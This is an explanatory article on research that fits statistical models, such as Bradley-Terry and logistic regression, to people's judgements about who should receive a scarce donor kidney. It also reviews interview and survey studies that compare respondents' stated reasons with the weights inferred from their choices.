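# Learning human moral judgements about scarce-resource allocation from stated reasons

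## The allocation problem and the idea of learning from judgements

Research on learning human moral judgements about scarce-resource allocation draws on computer science, moral psychology and ethics. Researchers describe people who all need something that only one of them can have, most often a donor kidney. They ask respondents who ought to get it and train a statistical model to predict the answers. Some also ask respondents for their reasons, either to feed them into the model or to check what it has learned. Supporters hope this will lead to software that helps hospitals and policymakers apply the values of the people their decisions affect. It is still unclear whether answers to invented cases capture those values in a usable form.

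### Why a kidney forces a moral choice

According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), about 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, the vast majority of whom need a kidney, and American surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants of all organs in 2025. HealthDay's *High Hurdles Thwart Kidney Patients' Pursuit Of Life-Saving Transplants* (2026) reports that nearly 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney and that 11 of them die each day. Both HealthDay figures come from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that manages parts of the US system.

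A donated kidney can go to only one patient, and some of the others will die waiting. Many other shortages can be shared, as when a hospital with too few nurses gives every patient a little less attention. Doctors can estimate how many years each candidate would gain from a kidney, but they cannot settle on medical grounds whether ten extra years for one person outweigh another person's longer wait. A lottery also depends on a moral judgement, because it treats equal chances as more important than any difference between the candidates. A patient who would gain two years has the same chance as one who would gain twenty.

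In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) recount what a transplant surgeon told them about one such decision. A phone call woke him at 3 a.m. with news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the organ, with no time to look at their charts. The story shows how poor the conditions for a moral judgement can be, though it may overstate how much one doctor usually decides. ABC News reports that in the national system, a computer lists matching patients in order of priority, and the transplant team accepts or declines the offer for the patient at the top. Much of the moral choice is therefore made in setting the rules that order the list.

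### What the official rules take into account

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets those rules and maintains the national matching registry. In its answers to patients' questions, OPTN explains that every donated kidney has a score from 0 to 100, based on facts about the donor such as age, weight and history of diabetes. A low score means the kidney is likely to work for a long time. Each candidate also has a score, based on four factors (age, time on dialysis, any earlier transplant, and diabetes), and a low score means the person is likely to live long with a transplant. Kidneys that score 20 or less go first to matching candidates who score 20 or less, then to other matching candidates.

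Other rules depart from that logic. Patients under 18 have priority for kidneys that score 35 or less, because a long wait can harm their growth and development. People whose immune systems would reject most kidneys often wait five years or more for a single offer, so they move up the list when a compatible organ appears. Credit for waiting time starts when a listed patient begins dialysis or reaches kidney failure. UNOS's *How we match organs* also lists distance from the donor's hospital and whether the candidate once donated an organ as factors. According to a US government infographic, *The Organ Transplantation System*, ethnicity, gender, religion and financial status play no part in matching.

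These rules contain moral positions, although they look technical. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* lists utility and equity among the principles behind allocation. Utility means the greatest net benefit to the community, and equity means a fair pattern of distribution. Matching kidneys expected to last a long time with patients expected to live many years serves utility. Giving extra priority to patients who would otherwise hardly ever get an offer serves equity, but it sometimes reduces the total years of life gained.

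Facts about a person's life that the official ranking does not use can still affect who gets a kidney, because the matching rules apply only to people already on the list and hospitals differ in whom they admit to it. A consultation paper by OPTN (2021) discusses non-medical criteria for admission, including incarceration and social support. A study of more than 720,000 patients, reported by HealthDay, found that only 19% of those referred by doctors for a transplant completed the evaluation, and that poor, unmarried and rural patients were among the least likely to do so.

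### The considerations that compete

Members of the public raise a wider range of considerations than the official lists include. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney and why. The interviewees cited the benefit to the patient, the urgency of the need, and the number of other people the transplant would help, such as the patient's children. Some considered whether the patient would take care of the new organ, and others held past drinking or crimes against the patient. Many worried about fairness, especially when a patient had no control over the feature being considered.

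Most interviewees held several of these values, which conflict with one another. Giving weight to dependents helps more people, but some interviewees thought it unfair to patients without children. Age predicts how much a patient will benefit, but some thought using it was discriminatory. Nearly all accepted time on the waiting list as a factor, but for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had already suffered, and others as a place in a queue that should be respected.

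Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that many people in their team's surveys wanted transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crime, and misbehaviour that caused the kidney disease. They cite those surveys as work in progress, so the claim is better evidence that the public and hospitals disagree than of how much they disagree. They argue for listening to the public partly because it pays for public hospitals and partly because it may have valid concerns that experts miss. They grant that the public can also be ignorant, confused or biased, so they propose correcting people's judgements before anyone relies on them.

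### A running example

The running example is case V1 from the survey in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which participants chose between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 3 |
| Obesity level | Obese | Normal weight |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |
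| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 |
| Hours of work per week after the transplant | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 5% | 5% |

The researchers built the case so that two features favour A (no drinking, no violent crimes), two favour B (children, healthier weight), and the other four are equal. "Violent crimes" meant convictions for offences such as murder, robbery or sexual assault.

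The official factors listed above give almost no help with V1, because waiting time, expected benefit and risk of rejection are the same for both patients. A and B differ in family, conduct and body weight, none of which appears on those lists. Doctors care about obesity because it can affect how a transplant turns out, but the years gained and the chance of rejection are already the same for both patients in V1. A respondent who still counts obesity against A may be thinking of surgical risks that the table leaves out, counting the same medical worry twice, or blaming A for being obese.

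### Judgements, reasons, preferences and values

A *judgement* is a person's answer to the question of who ought to receive the resource in a described case, for example that B should get the kidney in V1. A *stated reason* is what the person says or writes to justify the judgement, for example that three children depend on B. A *preference* is a tendency to favour one option over another, whether or not the person thinks it right. Someone may prefer that a friend get the kidney and still judge that a stranger ought to have it. Much of the literature uses "moral preferences" to mean judgements in this sense.

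A *value* is more general than any of these. It is a consideration, such as benefit or fairness, that a person treats as important across many cases. Values differ from *features*, which are the attributes of a candidate listed in the rows of the table above. A person's values explain why a feature matters to them, and one feature, such as the waiting list, can matter because of several values.

The difference between features and values is also the main argument for asking people for reasons. Suppose two respondents both choose B in V1, one because of the children and the other because A is obese. Further comparisons will tell them apart, since other cases vary the number of children and the patient's weight separately. Now suppose both count obesity against A, one as a surgical risk and the other as a fault. Their choices may agree until they meet a patient who is obese because of a genetic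 condition, where the second respondent has no ground for blame and the first may see the same risk as before. A model fitted only to their earlier choices would not have predicted this split, but a sentence from each respondent explaining their choice might have revealed it.

Reasons are useful in this way only if they bear some relation to how people choose, but the terms used to study that relation can be confusing. Economists contrast *stated preferences*, which people express in a survey or interview where nothing is at stake, with *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from real decisions. Keswani and colleagues use "revealed preferences" differently. They fit a model to each participant's survey choices, compute how important each feature is in that model (its *inferred weight*), and compare this with the importance the participant claimed for it (its *self-reported weight*).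 Economists would class both weights as stated preferences, because the survey did not allocate real kidneys.

The phrase "stated versus revealed" covers two gaps. The first is between the reasons people give and the choices they make in the same survey. The second is between their survey answers and what they would decide with a real organ and real patients. Either gap can be wide while the other is narrow. A respondent may accurately explain how they answered V1, then choose differently on a hospital committee with B's children waiting in the corridor. Evidence that people's reasons match their survey choices is therefore not evidence about their real decisions.

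### From described cases to a tested model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue against programming moral principles directly, because moral theorists disagree about which principles to use. They add that flexible principles such as justice and beneficence are too vague to program and conflict with each other, with no rule for resolving the conflict. The opposite approach is to give a learning system a large number of moral stories in people's own words, together with their verdicts, and let it find whatever patterns predict the verdicts. That takes an enormous amount of data, and the resulting model does not explain people's judgements in terms they would recognise as reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg settle on a hybrid, in which researchers first find out which features people regard as morally relevant, and then use machine learning to estimate how those features combine. Most of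 the work on kidneys follows this plan, in five steps: describe cases, collect judgements, collect reasons, fit a model, and test it on unseen cases.

The case descriptions limit what a model can learn, because it cannot give weight to a feature that no case mentions. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, the researchers chose eight features after reviewing transplant practice and earlier studies, and explained each one to participants. "Life years gained", for instance, meant the extra years a patient would live because of the transplant, so a patient who would live 7 years without it and 15 years with it gains 8. For most cases, a computer drew the values of all eight features independently at random. This produces some unlikely patients, but it lets a model separate the effects of features that tend to occur together in real life.

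The researchers collect judgements by showing a respondent two patients and asking which should have priority for the only available kidney. Keswani and colleagues gave each participant 60 such comparisons per session, for up to five sessions. Six cases, including V1, were repeated twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the two patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. A session was valid only if the participant passed its attention checks, in which one of the two patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney.

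Reasons are harder to collect, and the two studies from 2025 collected them differently. In the survey, participants who finished all five sessions rated and ranked the eight features by their influence and described their strategy in writing. These reasons, given after some 300 comparisons, apply to a whole pattern of answers. In the interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves on a hospital committee that designs allocation rules, gave them only three comparisons, and encouraged them to explain their thinking as they judged each one. These explanations are tied to particular cases, but three cases are far too few to fit a model to one person.

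In the fourth step, the researchers fit a model to the judgements. The simplest kind, usually a Bradley-Terry model, gives each feature a weight, adds up a score for each patient, and gives A a higher probability of being chosen the further A's score exceeds B's. Researchers can include stated reasons as additional data or use them separately to check the model. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the researchers trained their predictive models on choices alone, but they conclude that choices, even over several sessions, cannot show why a person's answers changed, and that future studies need data about people's reasoning.

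The last step tests the fitted model on judgements that were not used to fit it. To model individual participants, Keswani and colleagues trained on 80% of each person's answers and measured how often the model got the remaining 20% wrong. This test measures how well the model agrees with the respondent, so a model that reproduced a prejudiced person's answers without error would get a perfect score. A high score is also not evidence that the model reaches its predictions the way the person reached the judgements.

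Researchers have also used the same general procedure outside medicine. Keswani and colleagues mention earlier projects on distributing donated food and on whom a self-driving car should put at risk when harm is unavoidable. Most of the work on kidneys comes from an overlapping set of researchers at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University. Vijay Keswani, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg, Vincent Conitzer, Hoda Heidari and Breanna Nguyen co-wrote both 2025 studies, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (November 2025), the Duke authors acknowledge funding from OpenAI and their university, and Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he founded and owns the company Patient Preference Predictors.

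## Fitting a model to people's choices

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that treats every pairwise comparison as a contest. Each contestant has a positive strength, and a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If patient A has strength a and patient B has strength b, a respondent picks A with probability

P(A) = a / (a + b)

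The odds of picking A are therefore a to b, and the logarithm of those odds is ln a − ln b. If ln a is A's *score* and ln b is B's, the log-odds of choosing A equal A's score minus B's, which is the same as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Leads add up across comparisons, so if someone picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the model predicts that they will pick A over C 69% of the time.

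When a survey describes patients by eight features, there are too many possible patients to score each one separately, so researchers usually assume that a score is a weighted sum of the features. The log-odds are then a weighted sum of the differences between the two patients' feature values, and any feature with the same value for both patients has no effect.

Case V1 shows the arithmetic, using the invented model weights below. The obesity scale runs from normal weight to overweight to obese, so A is two levels above B.

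| Feature | Invented weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | +0.4 each | −3 | −1.2 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day | −0.5 each | −1 | +0.5 |
| Violent crimes | −0.6 each | −2 | +1.2 |
| Obesity | −0.3 per level | +2 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −0.1 |

A's score is 0.1 lower than B's, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 0.475. Under these weights, one violent crime lowers a patient's score by as much as one and a half children raise it. Doubling all four weights keeps these trade-offs the same but lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.450, so larger weights describe a respondent who answers more consistently.

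Fitting a model means running this calculation backwards. Suppose a respondent sees 100 pairs in which the patients differ only by one child, and picks the patient with the extra child in 60 of them. The odds are 60 to 40, and ln(60/40) is 0.405, close to the invented weight of 0.4. Real surveys vary many features at once, so researchers use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. It uses the feature differences to calculate the probability that the respondent picks A. It needs no constant term, because swapping the two patients' places on the screen should swap their probabilities.

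The method searches for the weights that make the respondent's actual answers most probable. At the best weights, for every feature, the sum over all comparisons of

(answer − predicted probability) × feature difference

is zero, where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the respondent picks patients with children more often than the current weights predict, the sum for dependents is positive and the search raises that weight. With enough varied comparisons the estimates settle near the true weights, provided the person really does judge by a weighted sum.

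### Survey weights in a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used Bradley-Terry estimates from a survey in an allocation program. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors. Longer cycles are possible, but exchanges keep them short because all the operations in a cycle have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A computer searches for the best set of swaps, often using priority weights set by a committee.

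To replace the committee's judgement, the researchers first needed to know which attributes people would accept. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They discarded any that the UNOS algorithm already used. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 to 5 for aspects of health that people regard as controllable, such as diet and drug use, and 44 to 9 for other health problems. Dependents (18 to 5) and criminal record (9 to 4) were left out of the model. Of the four features that separate A from B in V1, the model includes only drinking. The counts depend on what came to mind, and the instructions used age as an example. The researchers grant that more people might have endorsed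 criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly.

The researchers reduced each of the top three attributes to two values, which makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28. Half of them saw each pair in reverse order, in case position on the screen affected the answers. The researchers then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 pooled answers, with a separate strength for each profile.

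| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No major problem | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No major problem | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No major problem | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
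| 70 | 5 a day | No major problem | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the researchers set the top profile's strength to 1. The second profile's strength is 0.236, so the model gives the top profile a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%, of being chosen over it.

The fitting did not assume a weighted sum, so these strengths can be used to test that assumption. If a profile's score is the logarithm of its strength, being 30 instead of 70 adds between 2.2 and 2.7 to the score, depending on drinking and cancer. Light drinking adds between 1.8 and 2.3, and having no cancer adds between 1.1 and 1.4. A weighted sum is therefore a fair approximation for these pooled answers, with age having the largest weight.

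The adapted program solves the matching problem twice. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, ignoring their profiles. Then, among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total strength. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others each have type B and a donor of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not both. The standard program chooses between those two arbitrarily, whereas the adapted one chooses the patient with the stronger profile. Survey respondents never judged whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to let the weights reduce the number of transplants.

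In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the standard and adapted programs both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard program matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The change mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Pairs with easier blood-type combinations fared about the same under both programs.

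The matches barely changed when the researchers replaced the strengths with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). This is useful because the strengths are a poor measure of moral importance. The gap between 1 and 0.236 reflects how rarely people chose another patient over the top profile, and the researchers warn that it does not mean patients with that profile are four times as important to save. But the result depends on using the strengths as weights only to break ties. If a program could give up some transplants to favour certain patients, the size of the weights would determine how many it gave up.

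Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They would want finer distinctions than age 30 against age 70, expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff. Another weakness is that the model pools everyone's answers. If half the respondents always favoured the young and the other half ignored age, the model would give age a moderate weight that matched neither group. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses this variation between people, using survey data from the Duke team.

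### What a weighted sum cannot express

Fitting a separate model to each person removes the pooling problem, but a weighted sum may still misdescribe how that person judges. A respondent might think that violent offenders should not get a kidney while anyone else needs it. In V1 this person would pick A every time, because B has two convictions. The invented weights give A a probability of only 0.475, because B's three children offset the convictions.

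A heavier weight of −3 per crime puts A ahead by 4.7 and raises the probability of choosing A to 0.99, but it makes the model wrong about other pairs. Suppose two patients are alike except that one has a single conviction and the other has two. The model picks the first with probability 0.95, although the respondent rules out both and has no reason to prefer either. The error arises because a weighted sum subtracts points for every crime, while the respondent cares only whether there are any. If the survey contains both sorts of pair, the fitted weight will be a compromise that is wrong for both.

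Researchers can fix this fault by replacing the number of crimes with a yes-or-no feature, but they would have to know the rule beforehand, and respondents use different rules. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 10 of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it.

There is also a philosophical objection to adding up the features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that the importance of one moral factor can depend on which others are present. For example, a single weight for drinking cannot represent the view of someone who holds drinking against a patient only if the patient has no children.

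### Thresholds, rankings and points

With a threshold, a feature counts only if its value passes a cutoff. Suppose a respondent considers whether a patient has children but not how many, and having any is worth 0.4. B's advantage from children in V1 then shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4, and with the other weights unchanged, A's probability rises from 0.475 to 0.67.

An exclusion rule is a threshold that screens out a candidate before any weighing. Zhang, Ren and Li (2026), in *Logic-Logit*, apply this idea to choice in general. They cite evidence that people first use simple rules to decide which options to consider, then choose among those. The rules take an either-or form, such as "no violent convictions, or a conviction more than twenty years old". Their model learns such rules from people's choices, though not choices between patients.

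A lexicographic rule ranks the features by importance and decides by the first one on which the candidates differ. In V1, someone who ranks crime first picks A, and someone who ranks children first picks B. In a common variant, a difference counts only if it is large enough to notice. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines this variant as a lexicographic semiorder, with a random choice if no difference is large enough.

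The variant can produce choices that form a cycle. Suppose a respondent picks the patient who has waited longer, unless the gap is two years or less, in which case they pick the one who would gain more years of life. Patient X has waited six years and would gain 8, Y has waited four and would gain 10, and Z has waited two and would gain 12. The respondent picks Y over X and Z over Y, because each pair's waiting times differ by only two years. But they pick X over Z, because X has waited four years longer. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since X's score would have to be lower than Y's, Y's lower than Z's, and Z's lower than X's.

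Point-counting, or *tallying*, means counting how many features favour each patient and ignoring by how much. In V1, two features favour each patient, so a respondent who only counts features has to guess or use another rule.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn many such rules from the answers alone. For each feature, an editing function turns the raw value into points. The function can be a straight line, a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores, but it can't switch between rising and falling as the value increases. It can also depend on one other feature. For example, years gained might count only for patients without children. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. A weighted sum is the special case in which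 every editing function is a straight line.

The researchers tested the model on kidney comparisons from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, with about 383 usable answers per person in one group and 330 in the other. They also simulated five decision-makers, writing the rules for each. Each model learned from 70% of a person's answers and predicted the other 30%.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated decision-makers |
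|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Editing functions | 90% | 90% | 89% |

(The paper also lists a "Bradley-Terry" model that scores only 78% in the larger group, but that one computes its scores with a small neural network.)

For real people, the more flexible model gained at most a point over the weighted sum. One likely reason is that most features in these surveys took only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents, so a straight line and a step could differ only at the middle value. The decision trees did clearly worse, although a tree is itself a set of if-then rules. The comparison put them at a disadvantage, because the logistic regression worked from the differences between the patients, while the tree had to learn that A's children and B's children matter in the same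 way. *DT-PBO* (2025), which develops trees for paired comparisons, criticises an existing method for similarly making the tree learn two rules for one preference.

Cousins and colleagues put more stress on what their model reveals about a person. In the model fitted to one participant, P4, the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and years gained counted only when the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed both patterns. The difference in accuracy was small, at 78% against 76%, and both figures varied by four or five points between random splits of the data. The researchers could check the recovered rules against the true ones only for the simulated decision-makers, where the model recovered the steps they had built in at one dependent and at six years of waiting. They say that user studies are still needed to test whether the interpretations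 hold for real people.

This model did not beat the simpler ones for the simulated decision-maker who only tallied, probably because tallying compares two patients feature by feature and does not give each a separate total. Its probabilistic version also cannot represent the respondent who picks A over B in V1 every time. Cousins and colleagues prove that their assumptions rule out predicting any choice with certainty. The assumptions require the probability of choosing A over C to follow from how each compares with B, but if A and C are both certain to be chosen over B, those comparisons do not determine that probability. The model can still get arbitrarily close to certainty if its editing function has a large enough step at the first crime.

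### Choosing the next question

Comparing hundreds of pairs of patients is tedious, and many randomly drawn pairs reveal little about the respondent's judgements. If one patient is better on everything the respondent cares about, the answer is obvious in advance. In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next pair, so that the respondent has fewer questions to answer.

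One way is to pick the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. V1, at 0.475, would be a good candidate. But the probability can also be near 0.5 because the respondent really is torn, and then the answer is close to random. A Bayesian version avoids this by keeping track of all the weights that still fit the answers and looking for a pair for which they give different predictions. Suppose the weight on crime could still be −0.2 or −1.0. In V1, with the other weights as before, the first value gives A a probability of 0.29 and the second 0.67, so the respondent's answer helps to tell them apart.

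Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested both methods against random questions in 2024, using simulated respondents who answered up to 50 comparisons. They then violated the assumptions behind active learning one at a time. When a respondent's weights changed partway through, the results depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features, the Bayesian method usually overtook random questions again within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. The methods were still selecting cases based on answers that no longer reflected the respondent's views.

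The form of the model also mattered. When Keswani and colleagues fitted weighted sums to respondents who used if-then rules, the Bayesian method had a slight edge with many features, but with few features both active methods tended to do the same as random questions or worse. The active methods still helped when only a few features interacted, but their advantage shrank as respondents relied more on information that the survey did not include.

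The Bayesian method kept its lead even at high levels of noise when a respondent had fixed weights and made mistakes mainly on close calls. When the weights changed from one question to the next, active learning lost nearly all its advantage. Real respondents do change their answers to repeated cases, so it matters which kind of noise they show.

These respondents were all artificial, with preferences probably simpler than most people's, so the results show how active learning can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers or allowing for interactions between features, though both remedies work best when researchers already know which problems to expect.

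More recent work has improved how algorithms choose questions. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that their algorithms need fewer answers than existing ones on real preference data. But they designed the algorithms for people's ratings of language models, so the finding may not carry over to moral judgements. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that asks clinicians to compare treatment outcomes one pair at a time, up to a fixed number of questions. The method uses only outcomes observed in actual patients, so it does not ask about combinations that would be informative in theory but that no clinician would see.

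An active learning algorithm chooses questions that are informative for one kind of model, so the answers may be less useful for fitting another. If that model is a weighted sum, the algorithm won't particularly favour comparisons between two patients who both have convictions, which are the comparisons that would expose an exclusion rule. The survey may therefore have hardly tested such a rule if researchers later suspect one.

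## What people's stated reasons contain and whether they match their choices

Researchers who suspect that a respondent would never give a kidney to a violent offender can test this with more pairs of patients, or they can ask the respondent directly. Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they would decide between kidney patients, to find out whether the usual models can represent the steps people go through.

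The interviewees came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. Thirteen were women, the average age was 38, and the average political position was liberal. The counts below show which kinds of reasoning occur, but they are poor estimates of how common each kind is among the public because the group was so small and uneven.

Each interview opened with background on kidney failure and dialysis, followed by open questions about which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count. The interviewee then made three choices, each between two patients. Six features described each patient: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. A script built Comparison 1 from two features the person had just called relevant. Someone who cared about dependents and waiting time might have to choose between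 a patient with three dependents and one year on the list and a patient with no dependents and seven years on the list.

Everyone saw the same Comparisons 2 and 3. The researchers took them from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when the same pair came up again.

| | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main points for A | Five more years gained, one more dependent, healthier weight | Has a dependent, has waited longer |
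| Main points for B | Has waited two years longer, can work more hours | Gains 20 years, against 10 for A |
| Interviewees who chose A | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

### Pruning, ranking and counting points

Many interviewees began by discarding information. Most ignored working hours, because they thought them medically irrelevant or an unfair way to ration kidneys. Some also ignored features they cared about when the two patients differed little on them. In Comparison 2, participant P18 ignored time on the waiting list because they considered a two-year difference small. P18 also did not distinguish between one dependent and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". The only remaining feature was years of life gained, which favoured patient A.

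P4 ranked years of life first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on years gained, which is the lexicographic semiorder described earlier. P3 held to a ranking more loosely. P3 cared about waiting time but would still put a patient with one year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

P15 counted points. In Comparison 2, A got three (for dependents, years gained and weight) and B got two (for working hours and waiting time). P15 also said that dependents and years gained mattered more than the rest, so the method was partly a tally and partly a weighted sum. When the points were tied in Comparison 3, P15 used the most important feature to decide. People also combined these methods. For example, P4 ranked features but assigned points in some difficult cases.

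P4, P15 and P18 all chose A in Comparison 2, so a model fitted to choices would receive three identical answers. Suppose B had waited ten years longer than A instead of two. P4 refused to look at waiting time in that comparison, so would presumably still choose A. P15's tally would still be three to two, because a bigger gap earns no extra points. But P18 dropped waiting time only because the gap was small, and might well switch to B.

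Some explanations do not fit the case they are about. P17 reported giving waiting time more weight in Comparison 3 than in Comparison 2 because the patients in Comparison 3 were closer in dependents and years gained. But other interviewees' remarks put the gap in years gained at ten in Comparison 3 and five in Comparison 2, so P17 seems to have misread or misremembered one of the comparisons. Even if P17 had been right about the gaps, the weight might not have changed, because waiting time determines more choices when patients are otherwise similar, even if every weight stays fixed.

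After the three comparisons, the interviewers described five strategies and asked how well each matched what the person had done. The strategies were going with your gut, choosing the option you would regret least, choosing the one that gives you most satisfaction, following a series of if-then rules, and giving the features weights to add up or compare. Most people said weights fitted best, but when asked for more detail, they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues learned more from what people said while deciding than from these later descriptions, so surveys that ask for reasons only at the end may miss useful information.

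### What an explanation adds to a choice

When interviewees used thresholds, their explanations often showed where the cutoff came from. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four people concluded that waiting time becomes important at about five years, and P7 mentioned "hitting that 5 year mark". A model fitted to enough of P7's choices might find a step at five years, but it would not show that the step depended on a statistic P7 had heard a few minutes earlier. If better dialysis kept patients alive for fifteen years, P7 would presumably move the threshold, while someone who sees the list as a queue would have no reason to change anything.

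Real interviewees differed over patients' drinking, much as the two imagined respondents earlier differed over obesity. P7 wanted to know whether a patient had their drinking under control, because that affects how well the new organ will do. P8 held drinking against patients who had been warned of the consequences. If a patient has since completed treatment, that should satisfy P7, but P8 would still object.

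Explanations can also show what the case description left out. P2 and P11 thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely, but none of the comparisons gave anyone's age. In Comparison 3, P14 imagined a child who would be a young adult by the end of the ten extra years and chose A, but admitted they would probably lose sleep over the decision. Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty, and several said that more information might change their answer. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill such gaps differently at different times. Someone who imagines a toddler the first time and a teenager the next could reverse their choice without changing their values.

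Four interviewees changed their opinions about which features matter while explaining them. P8 and P11 reconsidered the role of dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons. P13 had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found them hard to ignore in Comparison 2 because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Keswani and colleagues interpret these changes as learning, and therefore suggest adding discussions to surveys. But the changes also mean that asking for a reason can alter the judgement, so a model trained on answers people gave without discussion may not predict what the same people would decide after talking the case through.

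The labels depend partly on the researchers' judgement. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and then discussed their differences, but a remark such as P17's could count as evidence of either a changing weight or a fixed one. A few interviewees, including P7 and P8, gave reasons that did not show a clear strategy across the comparisons. Either the interviews were too short to reveal one, or these people were responding to something they did not mention.

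### Reported weights and inferred weights

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews cannot reveal considerations that influenced people but that they did not mention. Their multi-session survey allows a partial check, because it collected hundreds of choices from each person before asking for an explanation. In an appendix to *Moral Change or Noise?*, they compare the explanations with the choices. Only the 132 people who finished all five sessions were asked to explain their choices, so the comparison covers an unusually persistent minority.

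Participants ranked the features, described their strategy in writing, and scored each feature from −3 (counted strongly against a patient) to +3 (counted strongly in their favour). The researchers inferred each person's weights by fitting a logistic regression to their choices and calculating Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among the features that contributed to it. They converted the scores and the Shapley values into shares of the total and measured the distance between the two sets of shares. They did the same with the features mentioned in the written descriptions, and compared the reported ranks with the ranks implied by the model.

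The paper shows the distances only in a plot. Its statistics compare four groups of participants, which the researchers formed based on how stable people's answers and fitted models were. The test for a difference between groups gave H(3) = 7.69, p = 0.05 for the scores; H(3) = 1.63, p = 0.65 for the ranks; and H(3) = 4.11, p = 0.25 for the written descriptions. These figures do not show whether the reports were accurate, because a high p-value means only that the researchers found no clear difference between the groups, which could all have been equally wrong.

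Keswani and colleagues call the result for the scores significant, but an H of 7.69 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and it was one of three tests. If the difference is real, its direction is unexpected, because the mismatch was apparently largest among people who answered repeated cases most consistently. The researchers think this is probably because these people relied on very few features but reported that several others had mattered too.

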